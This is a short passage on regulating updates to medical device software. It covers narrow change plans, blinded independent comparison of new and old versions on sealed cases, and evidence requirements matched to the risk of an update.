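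Keeping plans narrow answers part of this objection. The FDA excludes most changes in how makers may market a device from these plans because it finds them difficult to assess in advance. Independent testing would help with the rest. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent assessors compare the new version with the old one on sealed cases, without knowing which version they are judging. They also recommend matching the evidence to the risk. A small, low-risk change would need a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release, while a broad, high-risk change that is difficult to reverse would need a trial in real clinical work. Regulators could similarly let makers test minor updates themselves and require outside assessors for updates that could seriously harm many patients.
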